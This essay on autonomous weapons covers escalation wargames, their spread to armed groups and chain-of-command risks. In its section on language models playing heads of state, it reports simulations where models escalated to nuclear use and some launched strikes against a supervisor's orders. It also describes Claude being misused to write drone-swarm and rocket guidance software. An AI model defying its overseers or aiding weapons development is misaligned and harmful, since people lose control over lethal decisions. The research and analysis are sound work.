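Altmann and Sauer accept that their mechanism would not work if only one side had autonomous weapons. Their argument is strongest for two well-armed rivals whose forces operate close together, as in the Taiwan Strait, and much weaker for a state fighting an armed group.

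### RAND's wargame

RAND, an American research organisation, looked for these effects in a wargame that it described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players representing China, the United States and American allies fought over East Asia with large numbers of autonomous systems. RAND concluded that the systems' speed "did lead to inadvertent escalation".

In a move-by-move account from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation, people play a larger part in the escalation. China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American players. When the blockade failed, China began submarine operations that sank an uncrewed cargo ship, then shot down uncrewed aircraft hunting its submarines. The American and Japanese players decided this was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China answered with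 a missile attack on their fleets.

In this account, people chose the first deadly step. The machines contributed by making a move that the other side could not interpret, and by giving China targets that seemed safe to attack because nobody was on board. This route to war is believable but slower than an exchange of fire between algorithms, and the players had chances to stop. This was only one game, and different players might have stopped.

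The players also used autonomy to send messages. During an exercise, the United States and Japan set their ships' missile defences to fully automatic to show resolve, and China only watched. This would be risky in a real crisis because it would remove human approval when a mistake would matter most.

### When force risks fewer soldiers

Some also argue that autonomous weapons would make leaders more willing to choose war. A government that sends machines instead of pilots or infantry risks mostly money, rather than deaths it may have to explain to voters. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, makes this point about armed drones, which it thinks may make force politically easier to use because they seem less risky.

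Most of this effect doesn't depend on autonomy, because a remotely piloted drone already keeps its pilot out of danger. Autonomy would add to the effect by letting a state without many trained operators send far more drones. A lower threshold for using force isn't always bad, since it might also make a government more willing to stop a massacre. But leaders who expect few losses can be wrong about how the enemy will respond.

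*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) provides the best evidence on what happens after the first clash. Lin-Greenberg cites research finding that American presidents, officials and the public are more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft, but asks whether drones might then help contain a crisis. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

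To test the idea, Lin-Greenberg divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team thirty minutes to plan a response to the loss of an American reconnaissance aircraft. The scenarios were identical except that four teams had lost a drone and three had lost an aircraft with a crew of four.

| | Four teams that lost a drone | Three teams that lost a crewed aircraft |
| --- | --- | --- |
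| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned to recover wreckage or remains by force | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Typical tone | "We are not going to war over a Predator" | "The gloves are off" |

The three teams that chose strikes were exactly the three that had lost a crew. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the chance of that match would have been 1 in 35. Seven teams is still a small sample, so Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers. They too preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued.

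However, another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames found that leaders may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expect no retaliation. In a later book, Lin-Greenberg describes drones as adding "new rungs on the escalation ladder", according to Seed Daily. Whether drones lead to more wars or fewer depends on how much they increase the number of clashes and how much they reduce the chance that each one escalates. If they double the number of clashes but make each one a third as likely to escalate, there will be two-thirds as many escalations. If they quadruple the number of clashes, with the same reduction in risk, there will be a third more. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to know which case is closer to reality.

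The experiment also barely addresses the central fear about autonomous weapons, because its drones were remotely piloted and were the targets. In the drone boat example, an autonomous weapon kills people, and its government blames a software error. The other government would have to decide whether to believe this, knowing that a deliberate attacker would have every reason to say the same thing.

### Language models as heads of state

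Researchers have also had large language models, the technology behind chatbots, play heads of state in simulated crises. The model receives a description of a crisis and picks a policy rather than a target, so the results are relevant to AI advisers and planning tools but provide very little evidence about how a drone would behave.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes the best-known early experiment, by Rivera and colleagues in 2024. Five models each played eight countries through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in a few cases as far as nuclear attack. Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now obsolete, but the concern remains with newer ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues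 in which some of twelve later models launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most detailed follow-up simulation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides chose a public signal and a private action at the same time. GPT-5.2 escalated to tactical nuclear use or beyond in 64 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and Claude in 86 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession in any game.

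Payne also built in accidents, in which the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and only that model knew. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of games. In two games, an accident turned GPT-5.2's choice into all-out nuclear war. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war. Accidents were most dangerous when a side had already escalated almost that far.

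GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in games without a time limit and lost all of them, but when a scenario set a deadline, it crossed the nuclear threshold in every game and won three-quarters of them. If a model's caution disappears when time is short, tests without a deadline will make it look safer than it is.

Payne's tournament had no human players, so it cannot show that people would have done better. The closest comparison is a 2024 experiment that Payne cites, in which models and national security experts faced the same US–China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive and reacted strongly to how the researchers framed the scenario. They were older than the models Payne tested, so the gap may have changed.

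Small changes in wording can greatly alter the results. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision in a game they could always win by launching a nuclear weapon, with no possibility of retaliation. When their side was already winning comfortably, GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 English runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. In Japanese, Sonnet's rate fell to zero. When Touchent added an instruction to write all its analysis in English, the rate rose to 93 per cent. Because one added instruction can more than double the rate, it is not a good measure of what a model would advise in a real crisis, but this instability is a serious problem for anyone who wants predictable advice.

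### Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet Union's early-warning system signalled an American nuclear attack. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly told his superiors that it was a malfunction. He later said that the system had shown only five missiles, and that he thought a real first strike would involve many more.

Petrov doubted the alarm because he reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The warning system's software could compare a flash of light with the signature of a missile launch, but it could not make that judgment. Petrov also had a few minutes to think. Altmann and Sauer note that other Cold War false alarms, including one caused by a training tape, ended the same way because people had time to check. Missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, and bombers took hours.

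But one case can't prove that people are reliable. At the 95 per cent confidence level, a single success is compatible with any failure rate up to 95 per cent, and five successes out of five are compatible with a rate of up to 45 per cent. The historical record is also biased, because if an officer had made the opposite choice, there might be no survivors to record it. Petrov did not control any missiles, and his superiors might have decided not to launch even if he had reported an attack. Deliberation can also go wrong, as it did on the Vincennes.

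A future Petrov might find it harder to recognize a false alarm. Ariga (2026) writes in *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance* that a warning of a missile launch over the Korean peninsula would today probably pass through automated processing, software that combines data from several sensors, and a chain of networks before it reached a person. That person might see one confident conclusion instead of the separate signals. Horowitz adds that developers would have to train an AI warning system on simulated attacks, since there is no large set of real ones, and that automation bias might stop an officer from questioning the system. But Horowitz doubts that militaries would fully automate their warning systems, because they test equipment carefully and would lose so much by a mistake.

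### Could AI help leaders in a nuclear crisis?

The political scientists Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes argue that AI could help if it complements leaders' judgement rather than replacing it. Frightened leaders tend to see an adversary's defensive moves as preparations for attack, and to overlook how threatening their own moves look to the other side. Software could suggest other explanations for the adversary's actions, or point out that a precautionary alert may look like the first step of a strike. It would not be impaired by lack of sleep, and it might raise a possibility that advisers were afraid to mention.

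James Johnson, who studies nuclear strategy, takes the opposite view, arguing that AI decision support would be "fundamentally destabilizing" because it would replace human empathy, intuition and critical thinking. The disagreement is partly about how leaders would use these systems. A leader who asks for three other explanations of a troop movement still has to judge which is right, but one who asks for the probability of attack may treat the answer as a fact.

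Payne's games give some support to each side. In one, Claude identified that both countries might be mistaking defensive preparations for a first strike and de-escalated, which is close to what Wheeler and Holmes hope for. In another, it described an "extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and then escalated sharply. Both analyses would have been useful to a president, but the second only if the president read the warning and ignored the recommendation. That takes time, which a president whose automated forces were already exchanging fire might not have.

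## How do autonomous weapons reach armed groups and terrorists?

Many armed groups now attack with drones, but by early December 2026 nobody had confirmed that any had used a drone that chose its own target. Critics of autonomous weapons fear that groups that already have drones will find this step easy, because it consists largely of software and requires no factory or air force. The difficulty would depend on how a group gets the weapon and how much of the work it must do itself.

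### Five routes

States can give armed groups finished weapons. Iran gave anti-ship missiles to Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia, which fired two of them during its war with Israel in July 2006. One hit an Israeli warship and killed four sailors. The other, by most accounts, sank a merchant ship with an Egyptian crew. These missiles use their own radar to find a ship at the end of their flight, and it is disputed whether that makes them autonomous. Armed groups have therefore had, for at least twenty years, weapons that can home in on the wrong target.

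States also send drone operators to armed groups. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites reports that Ukraine sent about 150 drones and 20 experienced operators to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the group that overthrew the Syrian government in December 2024. The help apparently made only a modest difference, because the group had been making drones since 2019.

Armed groups can also capture weapons. When one side in Libya's civil war abandoned an air base in May 2020, it left behind a nearly intact Pantsir S-1, a Russian-made air defence system, which an armed group took to the town of Zuwarah. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported that the group gave it up only after negotiations with the government and a foreign state. The United States later acquired it and flew it out of the country. A crashed drone with its software intact would be harder to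 find than a missile truck because it fits in a rucksack. Its new owner would still have to get past any encryption and work out how it functions. States have managed this with captured drones. For example, Kempkey and colleagues note that the American LUCAS attack drone is a copy of a captured Iranian Shahed.

Buyers on the black market risk being reported by the seller. Grégoire Moutaux, a French far-right extremist, offered a Ukrainian serviceman €16,000 for rifles, grenade launchers and explosives to use in attacks during the 2016 European football championship. The serviceman told Ukraine's security service, which let the sale go ahead and arrested Moutaux at the border. In Libya, by contrast, the UN panel found that someone had brought in a Warmate, a Polish loitering munition, but could not identify the supplier or the user.

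Civilian shops sell many of the parts needed to build a small attack drone, including compact computers that can run image recognition. A Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 contained a chip that Nvidia had not designed for weapons, according to Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026).

Finally, armed groups can copy targeting software or write their own, and use it to make drones they already own autonomous. Theft, leaks and AI coding tools all make this easier.

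### What changes when the weapon is software

In the 1980s the United States gave Afghan fighters more than 2,000 Stinger anti-aircraft missiles. The CIA later tried to buy back the unused ones, but about 600 were still missing in 1996. Each missing Stinger could bring down at most one aircraft, and its battery was decaying. By contrast, a group can keep using an autonomous weapon's software and copy it at almost no cost. Buying the software back would be unreliable because the seller may have kept a copy.

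Autonomy would also spare a group from having to train pilots. If a group needs 50 pilots and its instructor can train five a month, training them takes ten months, and the group has to start again if an air strike kills them. Writing software that could do the same job might take as long, but installing it on each drone would take minutes.

A drone that needs no radio link would be harder to jam, and its operators would be harder to find, because radio transmissions can reveal their location. Avoiding detection may matter more to an armed group than to an army, since the group can't easily replace its few skilled people.

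However, a stolen program may not work on a different drone. The group using it would need someone who could adapt it to the drone's cameras and controls, and test whether it still recognised the right targets in a new landscape. The group would also need someone to fix the program once the enemy learned to fool it.

### Armed drones from Mosul to the Sahel

Islamic State was the first armed group to use small armed drones on a large scale, though people flew them and chose the targets. In October 2016 one of its drones, rigged with a hidden bomb, killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq. During the battle for Mosul that winter, its pilots dropped grenades from hobby quadcopters. General Raymond Thomas, then head of US special operations, later described a day when the group flew 70 drones, with 12 in the air at one point, and nearly halted the Iraqi advance. Islamic State organized the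 effort formally, with workshops, foreign buyers and standard forms for recording missions. The campaign dwindled after the group lost the city.

The Houthis have used far more capable drones, mostly based on Iranian designs, to attack Saudi Arabia and, from late 2023, ships in the Red Sea. In July 2024 one flew more than 2,000 km to Tel Aviv and killed a man. But a long-range drone of this kind usually flies to coordinates that someone entered before launch, so a person chose the target even though nobody was steering. Some Houthi anti-ship missiles have seekers, which raise the same question about definitions as Hezbollah's. There is no public confirmation that the group has a drone that searches for targets by itself.

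Drug cartels in Mexico carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023, according to figures that Kempkey and colleagues cite. Ukrainian authorities have investigated reports that people linked to cartels joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using a camera on the nose. Those reports date from 2025, so such training can't explain the earlier growth. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that human skill has spread from war zones so far, but AI has not.

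Armed groups in the Sahel also seem to rely on drones piloted by people. JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, has dropped improvised bombs from commercial quadcopters in Mali and Burkina Faso since about 2023, and has reportedly used FPV drones as well. Separatists in northern Mali have reportedly piloted drones through fibre-optic cables, like those used in Ukraine. No public evidence up to late 2026 shows either group using software to select targets.

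Armed groups and terrorists may not have needed autonomous weapons. Coordinates are enough to hit a building, because it does not move. A remote pilot a few kilometres away can hit a parked vehicle, especially if the soldiers guarding it have no jammer. Autonomy becomes more attractive as defences improve, so its slow spread so far may partly reflect weak defences.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim of an autonomous attack outside a war between states concerns the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter that dives on its target and explodes. In March 2020, Libya's internationally recognised government attacked forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. A UN panel wrote a year later that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. It said users had programmed these weapons to attack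 without a data link to the operator.

The panel listed Turkey as having transferred the Kargu-2 to Libya in breach of a UN arms embargo. It did not describe any particular Kargu-2 attack or establish that one had taken place without a link to an operator. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) pointed out that the panel also did not say for certain that such a weapon had killed anyone. A news article by James Vincent, reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, made similar points but reported that Haftar's forces had "suffered significant casualties". The panel used those words to describe Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems.

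Aviation Week's *UN* traced the claim about autonomy to a footnote citing a single confidential source, but that footnote is attached to a sentence about jamming, two sentences after the claim. The panel based its wider account of the fighting on confidential military sources, UN reporting, published research and social media, and did not say which of them supported the claim.

The manufacturer, STM, denied it. According to EurAsian Times, its chief executive, Ozgur Guleryuz, said that an operator presses a button to attack and can cancel until the last moment. He said the drone used autonomy only for navigation and for telling people, animals and vehicles apart. This is hard to reconcile with STM's marketing, which described an autonomous mode and algorithms that could respond to targets such as a "vehicle, person etc."

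Zachary Kallenborn, an American researcher who studies drones and unconventional weapons, thinks the panel "heavily implies" that the Kargu-2 used AI to attack. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, is more sceptical. He says the drone could work autonomously but we don't know whether it did. McDonald's reading seems safer, because a weapon programmed to work without a link to an operator may still have had one. Kallenborn himself observed that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether or not it is operating autonomously.

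Even if the attack was autonomous, it was not a case of terrorists obtaining such a weapon. A state had supplied it to a government, along with military advisers. But in Libya, government forces and armed groups were hard to tell apart. The panel noted that people smugglers under UN sanctions had openly joined the government's offensive, though nothing suggests that they handled the Kargu-2.

### What guidance costs after Ukraine

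The war in Ukraine has made guidance software an ordinary product. In July 2025 Auterion, a drone software company, said it would deliver 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine under a Pentagon contract worth nearly $50 million, or about $1,500 each. Ukrainian companies sell simpler modules that add much less to the price of a drone. These products mostly provide terminal guidance, so a pilot still chooses the target. The makers sell them to armed forces, not to the public, but with tens of thousands of kits at the front, an enemy or a thief has many chances to obtain one.

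Whether such a kit saves money depends on its price. For example, a $500 FPV drone might hit its target 15 per cent of the time with a pilot alone and 75 per cent of the time with guidance. These rates are the midpoints of the CSIS estimates for Ukraine.

| | Cost of each drone | Average cost of each hit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot alone | $500 | About $3,300 |
| With a $1,500 kit | $2,000 | About $2,700 |
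| With a $300 module | $800 | About $1,100 |

A $1,500 module yields a modest saving, which would disappear if the module improved accuracy much less than assumed. A $300 module would cut the cost by two-thirds. These figures assume heavy jamming. A group whose enemies rarely jam would gain less, because its pilots would already hit more often.

### Russian freelancers and a rocket workshop in Yemen

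AI systems can now help write software for autonomous weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described a small team in Russia that had used Claude to write software for a swarm of explosive FPV drones. The team wanted drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. It trained an image classifier on combat footage from Ukraine to sort targets into "enemy" and "friendly". Anthropic says the team tested the swarm in simulation and loaded some of the code onto circuit boards, but it does not report any flights.

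Anthropic judged the group to be freelancers rather than a Russian state body. They had links to a university and claimed state funding, which Anthropic could not verify. Eight of their nine accounts were used only for ordinary freelance work. This suggests a few commercial programmers can now attempt a project that used to need a defence company, though making it work in combat is much harder.

A case in Yemen may be more relevant to armed groups. A team in the north, where most people live under Houthi rule, used Claude in place of human software engineers to develop guidance for rockets and missiles. Anthropic did not name the Houthis. The team ran several copies of the model at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude to work out why. The rockets were meant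 to home in on targets in the last phase of flight, but Anthropic doesn't describe them as choosing those targets themselves.

Both teams already had hardware and some expertise, as did the others in Anthropic's weapons cases. The report is therefore weak evidence that AI lets complete beginners build weapons, and better evidence that it saves capable people from hiring specialists. That benefit is probably growing. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that within a year models had become better at tasks such as optimising drone software, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

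Anthropic banned the accounts and introduced new filters for weapons work, but a ban does not delete code the user has already saved. The Yemeni team had built a simulation toolkit that worked offline without Claude, and in another case a Chinese military researcher ran a separate AI model on a private network. Anthropic can see only what happens on its own services, so no one can estimate the total from its six cases of weapons-related misuse.

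### The Kalashnikov argument and Horowitz's reply

In 2015 thousands of AI researchers and other public figures signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. The signatories predicted that these weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They argued that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, would need no rare materials, so every major military could mass-produce them cheaply. They expected the weapons to then reach terrorists, dictators and warlords through the black market.

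The letter was largely right about the price of the parts, but less convincing in treating price as nearly the only factor. Horowitz had already proposed a different account in his 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*. His adoption-capacity theory predicts who will take up a military innovation from what it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it well. Expensive innovations that require little change spread among the rich, while cheap ones that require great change spread among organisations young or flexible enough to adapt.

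Suicide bombing is Horowitz's main example from armed groups. It costs little, but a group has to recruit people who will die and justify their deaths to its supporters. Older groups with established methods, such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, did not adopt it in this form, while newer ones such as Hamas did. The first two rows below are his cases, and the others apply his reasoning to drones.

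| Innovation | Cost | Change required | Who adopts it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft carriers | Very high | Great | A handful of navies |
| Suicide bombing | Low | Great for established groups | Mainly newer groups |
| Grenades dropped from hobby drones | Low | Small | Many groups within a few years |
| Autonomous drones developed in-house | Moderate | Great | Probably a few large, organised groups |
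| Autonomous drones bought ready to use | Low or moderate | Small | Probably many groups |

Much therefore depends on who develops the targeting software. A group that wrote its own would need programmers, suitable images, somewhere to test and time to learn from failures. Islamic State at its height might have managed this, and the Houthis might now, but a cell of five people probably could not. If a state or company developed the software and the finished product leaked, that cell might need little more than the instructions. In that case, Horowitz's theory predicts nearly the same outcome as the open letter.

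AI coding tools make the theory harder to apply, because they can replace some of the organisation that a group would otherwise have to build. The Yemeni team arranged its copies of Claude much like a small engineering department. But the copies could not replace the test range, and the project ran into trouble at the testing stage.

A group also has to want autonomous weapons. A 2025 review by David Wells, which Kempkey and colleagues cite, found that terrorists' use of generative AI was still "largely ad hoc and experimental", and found no public case in which it gave them an ability they would otherwise have struggled to get. Bombs and rifles are simpler alternatives that need no software updates. Groups that depend on local people for money and recruits also have a reason to avoid weapons that might kill those people by mistake.

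### Swarms as weapons of mass destruction

Kallenborn argues that some autonomous drone swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction. A swarm is a group of drones that share information and coordinate their movements. A large, armed, fully autonomous swarm could kill a great many people, and its users could not be sure it would tell soldiers from civilians. Kallenborn thinks this combination of scale and poor control makes such a swarm more like chemical or biological weapons than ordinary guided ones.

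The number of deaths is roughly the number of drones multiplied by the share that reach a victim and the number of people each of those kills. A thousand drones that each killed one person half of the time would kill 500. The toll from one truck bomb in Mogadishu in October 2017 approached 600. A group would also have to buy, arm, store and launch a thousand drones without anyone noticing. Autonomy would remove the need for a thousand pilots, which is the main reason to take Kallenborn's argument seriously, but it would help less with getting explosives, which police already watch for.

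In a 2018 paper with Philipp Bleek, Kallenborn also warned that swarms could deliver chemical, biological or radiological agents. Each drone could then kill more people, but the group would first have to obtain the agent, which has usually been the harder problem.

Kempkey and colleagues say that nobody has yet observed a swarm in operational use that selects and attacks targets without human input. By 2025 Ukrainian units were using software that let a few drones coordinate an attack after one operator had chosen the target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, calls the ten drones in Ukraine's 2024 test a swarm, but the published accounts do not show that they coordinated with each other.

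Kempkey and colleagues treat the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the severity of each attack. They expect skills from war zones mainly to raise the chance of success. They think an increase in severity is unlikely for now, because groups are passing on flying skills and not AI. If AI spreads by the same routes, they think an increase in severity becomes "a realistic possibility", a phrase British intelligence analysts use for a probability of about 40 to 50 per cent. This estimate covers whether severity will rise at all, not by how much, so it is not the chance of a mass killing.

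### Jammers, interceptors and export controls

Most cheap defences against small drones jam the radio link or the satellite navigation signal. A drone that steers by its own camera may need neither. Police and soldiers would then have to rely more on physical barriers, guns, interceptor drones, lasers or microwave weapons. Many of these cost more and protect a smaller area, and some are dangerous to use above a crowd.

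Imperfect defences are still useful, but an attacker can improve the odds of getting past them by sending more drones. If a defence has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each drone, independently of the others, a single drone gets through 10 per cent of the time, but at least one of ten gets through about 65 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). An army can concentrate its defences around a headquarters, but a government cannot protect every market, stadium and bus station that way, so autonomous drones would probably add more to the danger for civilians than for well-equipped soldiers.

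If defenders found a decoy that fooled a group's copied software, the group could not easily fix the fault without engineers.

Export controls work best on large, specialised equipment. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among 35 states, places its strictest controls on missiles and drones that can carry 500 kg for at least 300 km. A quadcopter carrying a grenade falls far below those limits. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate controls on weapons and goods with both civilian and military uses, covers more of the relevant equipment, including some thermal cameras. But controlling every small computer that can recognise objects would also affect makers of farm machinery, security cameras and toys.

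Buyers can also go through other countries. In one of Anthropic's cases, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to seek German magnetic sensors through a distributor in China. Briefings to the manager's director called the intermediary country a "sanctions-neutral jurisdiction" and openly described the arrangement as a way around European controls. The controls still made the purchase slower and more expensive. That might have deterred a small armed group with no friendly distributor, but probably not one backed by a state.

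Arms can also get through when inspectors suspect a ship but cannot board it. In June 2020 a European naval mission tried three times to inspect the Cirkin, a cargo ship that the UN panel linked to arms deliveries to Libya. The crews of three Turkish frigates said the ship was under their protection, and it unloaded in Misrata the next day. Better lists of controlled parts would not have helped, because the inspectors already suspected the ship.

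If states made fewer autonomous weapons, armed groups would have fewer to steal or copy and would have to do more of the difficult work themselves. State supply, capture and black-market sales all depend on weapons made for armies. States also pay for the research, collect the combat footage and train the people who know what works. Opponents of new limits on states often reply that armed groups would ignore the limits and build weapons from civilian parts. That is true of some groups, and no treaty between governments would take quadcopters off the shelves.

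Restraint could achieve more before a technology has spread. Terminal guidance is already widespread, and neither Russia nor Ukraine is likely to give it up during the war. Software that reliably finds and attacks people without any human choice is rarer, so states still have more to gain by keeping it off the market.

### What a first confirmed attack would change

An autonomous attack by an armed group would be hard to confirm. Investigators would need to show that no person had picked the target, which witnesses could not tell from watching the drone. Wreckage can help. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators found an AI chip but no parts for remote piloting, which is much stronger evidence of autonomy than a manufacturer's brochure. Even then, a person might have entered the target's position before launch, so investigators would also need to recover the software or find out what instructions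 the group had given the drone.

If an armed group succeeded in attacking with an autonomous weapon, the implications would depend on how it had obtained the weapon. If Iran or another state had supplied the drone, that state's rivals would know whom to threaten or sanction. If the group had captured it, the attack would raise questions about how armies lock their software. A drone built from civilian parts and widely available software would be the most worrying, because other groups could do the same without a state supplier or captured weapons. It would also be strong evidence that the organisational barrier in Horowitz's theory no longer kept such groups from adopting these weapons.

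Airports, prisons and organisers of large events could no longer rely on jamming as their main defence. Police would also lose the radio signal that can lead them to a pilot, and the people responsible might be far away when the drone took off. If several hostile groups and states had similar drones, a government might retaliate against the wrong one.

A single attack would still be weak evidence about the risk of mass killing. A drone that found and struck one lorry by itself would show that a group could make or obtain a working weapon once, perhaps after many failures. Launching hundreds of drones together would require money, explosives, storage and people who could keep the plan secret. How quickly a second group managed a similar attack would be better evidence of how far the weapon was likely to spread.

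## What happens to the chain of command when machines carry out the orders?

A state that keeps its autonomous weapons away from armed groups still has to make sure the weapons obey the right people. In human forces, this depends on the chain of command, the line of designated people who exercise lawful authority over the force.

An order usually starts out vague. A president approves the capture of an island, an admiral turns this into tasks for ships and aircraft, and several levels down a lieutenant tells a crew which building to fire at. Each officer also passes on the commander's intent, which is the purpose behind the order, so that people lower down can adapt when the plan fails. Reports travel back up the same chain, and senior officers change their orders in response.

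Subordinates can also question, delay or refuse an order. They rarely do, but it can matter a great deal. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the lawmakers out. His soldiers did not do so. A colonel told reinforcements on their way there not to cross a bridge. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 lawmakers voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it gave part of the credit to soldiers who carried out their orders only half-heartedly.

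If machines carry out the orders, leaders might be unable to recall an order, and an intruder might forge one. There might also be nobody responsible for the result and nobody to refuse an unlawful order.

### Orders that nobody can recall

Soldiers sometimes keep fighting because they don't know a war is over. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant, fought on the Philippine island of Lubang until 1974 because he thought the leaflets announcing Japan's surrender were fake. He stopped only when his former commander flew in and relieved him of duty. Most isolated soldiers pick up clues that something has changed, but a drone that only compares camera images with a target profile cannot.

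Engineers have to decide in advance what a weapon does when it loses its communications link. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an essay for the research group Forethought, points out that nuclear forces follow different rules. Bombers sent up on a warning turned back unless they received an authenticated order to strike, whereas nobody can recall a missile after launch. Torges suggests that autonomous forces could likewise stop escalatory actions but continue defensive ones when they lose contact.

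Suppose a government sends out 200 drones on a three-hour search for targets, then agrees to a ceasefire after one hour. If jamming has cut off 30 per cent of them, 60 drones will keep searching for targets to attack for up to two more hours. The designers could make every drone turn back after ten minutes without contact. But then the enemy could stop the whole attack by jamming the drones for ten minutes, and resistance to jamming was one of the main reasons for making them autonomous.

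### Forged orders and stolen keys

Human checks on orders do not always protect the side that deserves it, and in 1944 one officer's doubts about an order saved a dictator. On 20 July, German officers who had just tried to kill Hitler used Valkyrie, an emergency plan he had approved, to order the reserve army to take control of Berlin. Major Otto Remer's battalion sealed off the government quarter as instructed. Then the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, put Remer on the telephone to Hitler. Remer recognised his voice and turned against the plotters.

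Machines can check who sent an order more reliably than Remer could. The sender attaches a digital signature made with a secret key, and the weapon uses a matching public key to check who signed the order and whether anyone has altered it. American nuclear forces have long used secret codes for similar purposes.

But Torges notes that nuclear crews pass on a launch order unchanged, so even the last crew can check that it came from the top, while an order to take an island has to become hundreds of smaller orders. The president cannot sign each one. If software does this work, it must sign the smaller orders with its own key, and the weapons must accept that key. Anyone who takes control of the software can then send those weapons orders with valid signatures. If one such system coordinated 20 swarms of 50 drones, a single intrusion would give control of 1,000 drones. To gain the same control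 over a human force, an intruder might have to deceive or bribe 20 officers without any of them reporting it.

### Who answers for a machine's war crime?

The best-known argument about responsibility comes from the philosopher Sparrow (2007). In *Killer Robots*, he imagines an aircraft run by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The AI has not malfunctioned and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face war crimes charges.

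Sparrow considers blaming the programmers, the commander or the machine, and rejects all three. The programmers built a system that would learn and act in ways they could not predict, so it seems unfair to blame them for this choice. The commander did not order the killing, and is no more responsible for it than for a soldier's disobedience. Punishing the machine would be meaningless unless it could suffer. But a machine that could suffer might well have moral standing, and sending it to war in place of a soldier would then still expose someone to harm.

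Sparrow argues that someone must be responsible for deaths in war, because otherwise we treat our enemies "like vermin". We also owe their families an explanation of who killed them and why. Sparrow accepts that some accidents of war are nobody's fault, but thinks it unethical to use a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible. Requiring a human to approve each attack would solve the problem only for a while, because the pressures that lead armies to buy such weapons would also lead them to drop the requirement.

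The most persuasive reply compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, note that a child may be too immature to bear full responsibility for a killing, but nobody doubts that Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, is responsible for what they did. Anyone who arms a person not fully competent to use a weapon must answer for the result. By the same reasoning, generals and ministers who deploy a machine that is only partly competent are responsible for its killings, however unpredictable it is.

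Simpson and Müller think that some deaths may be nobody's fault. If an engineer builds a bridge to a sensible standard and a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, nobody is to blame for the deaths. A company that sells a malaria drug is responsible for its side effects, but may not deserve blame if they are as rare as regulators had agreed to accept. Similarly, there could be nobody to blame when a well-tested weapon occasionally kills the wrong person. They think the moral question is then whether the weapon distributes the risk of death fairly, and that governments have a duty to regulate it accordingly.

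Others dispute different parts of the argument. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high enough standing could write a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that it is incoherent to imagine a machine that makes genuine decisions but bears no responsibility for them.

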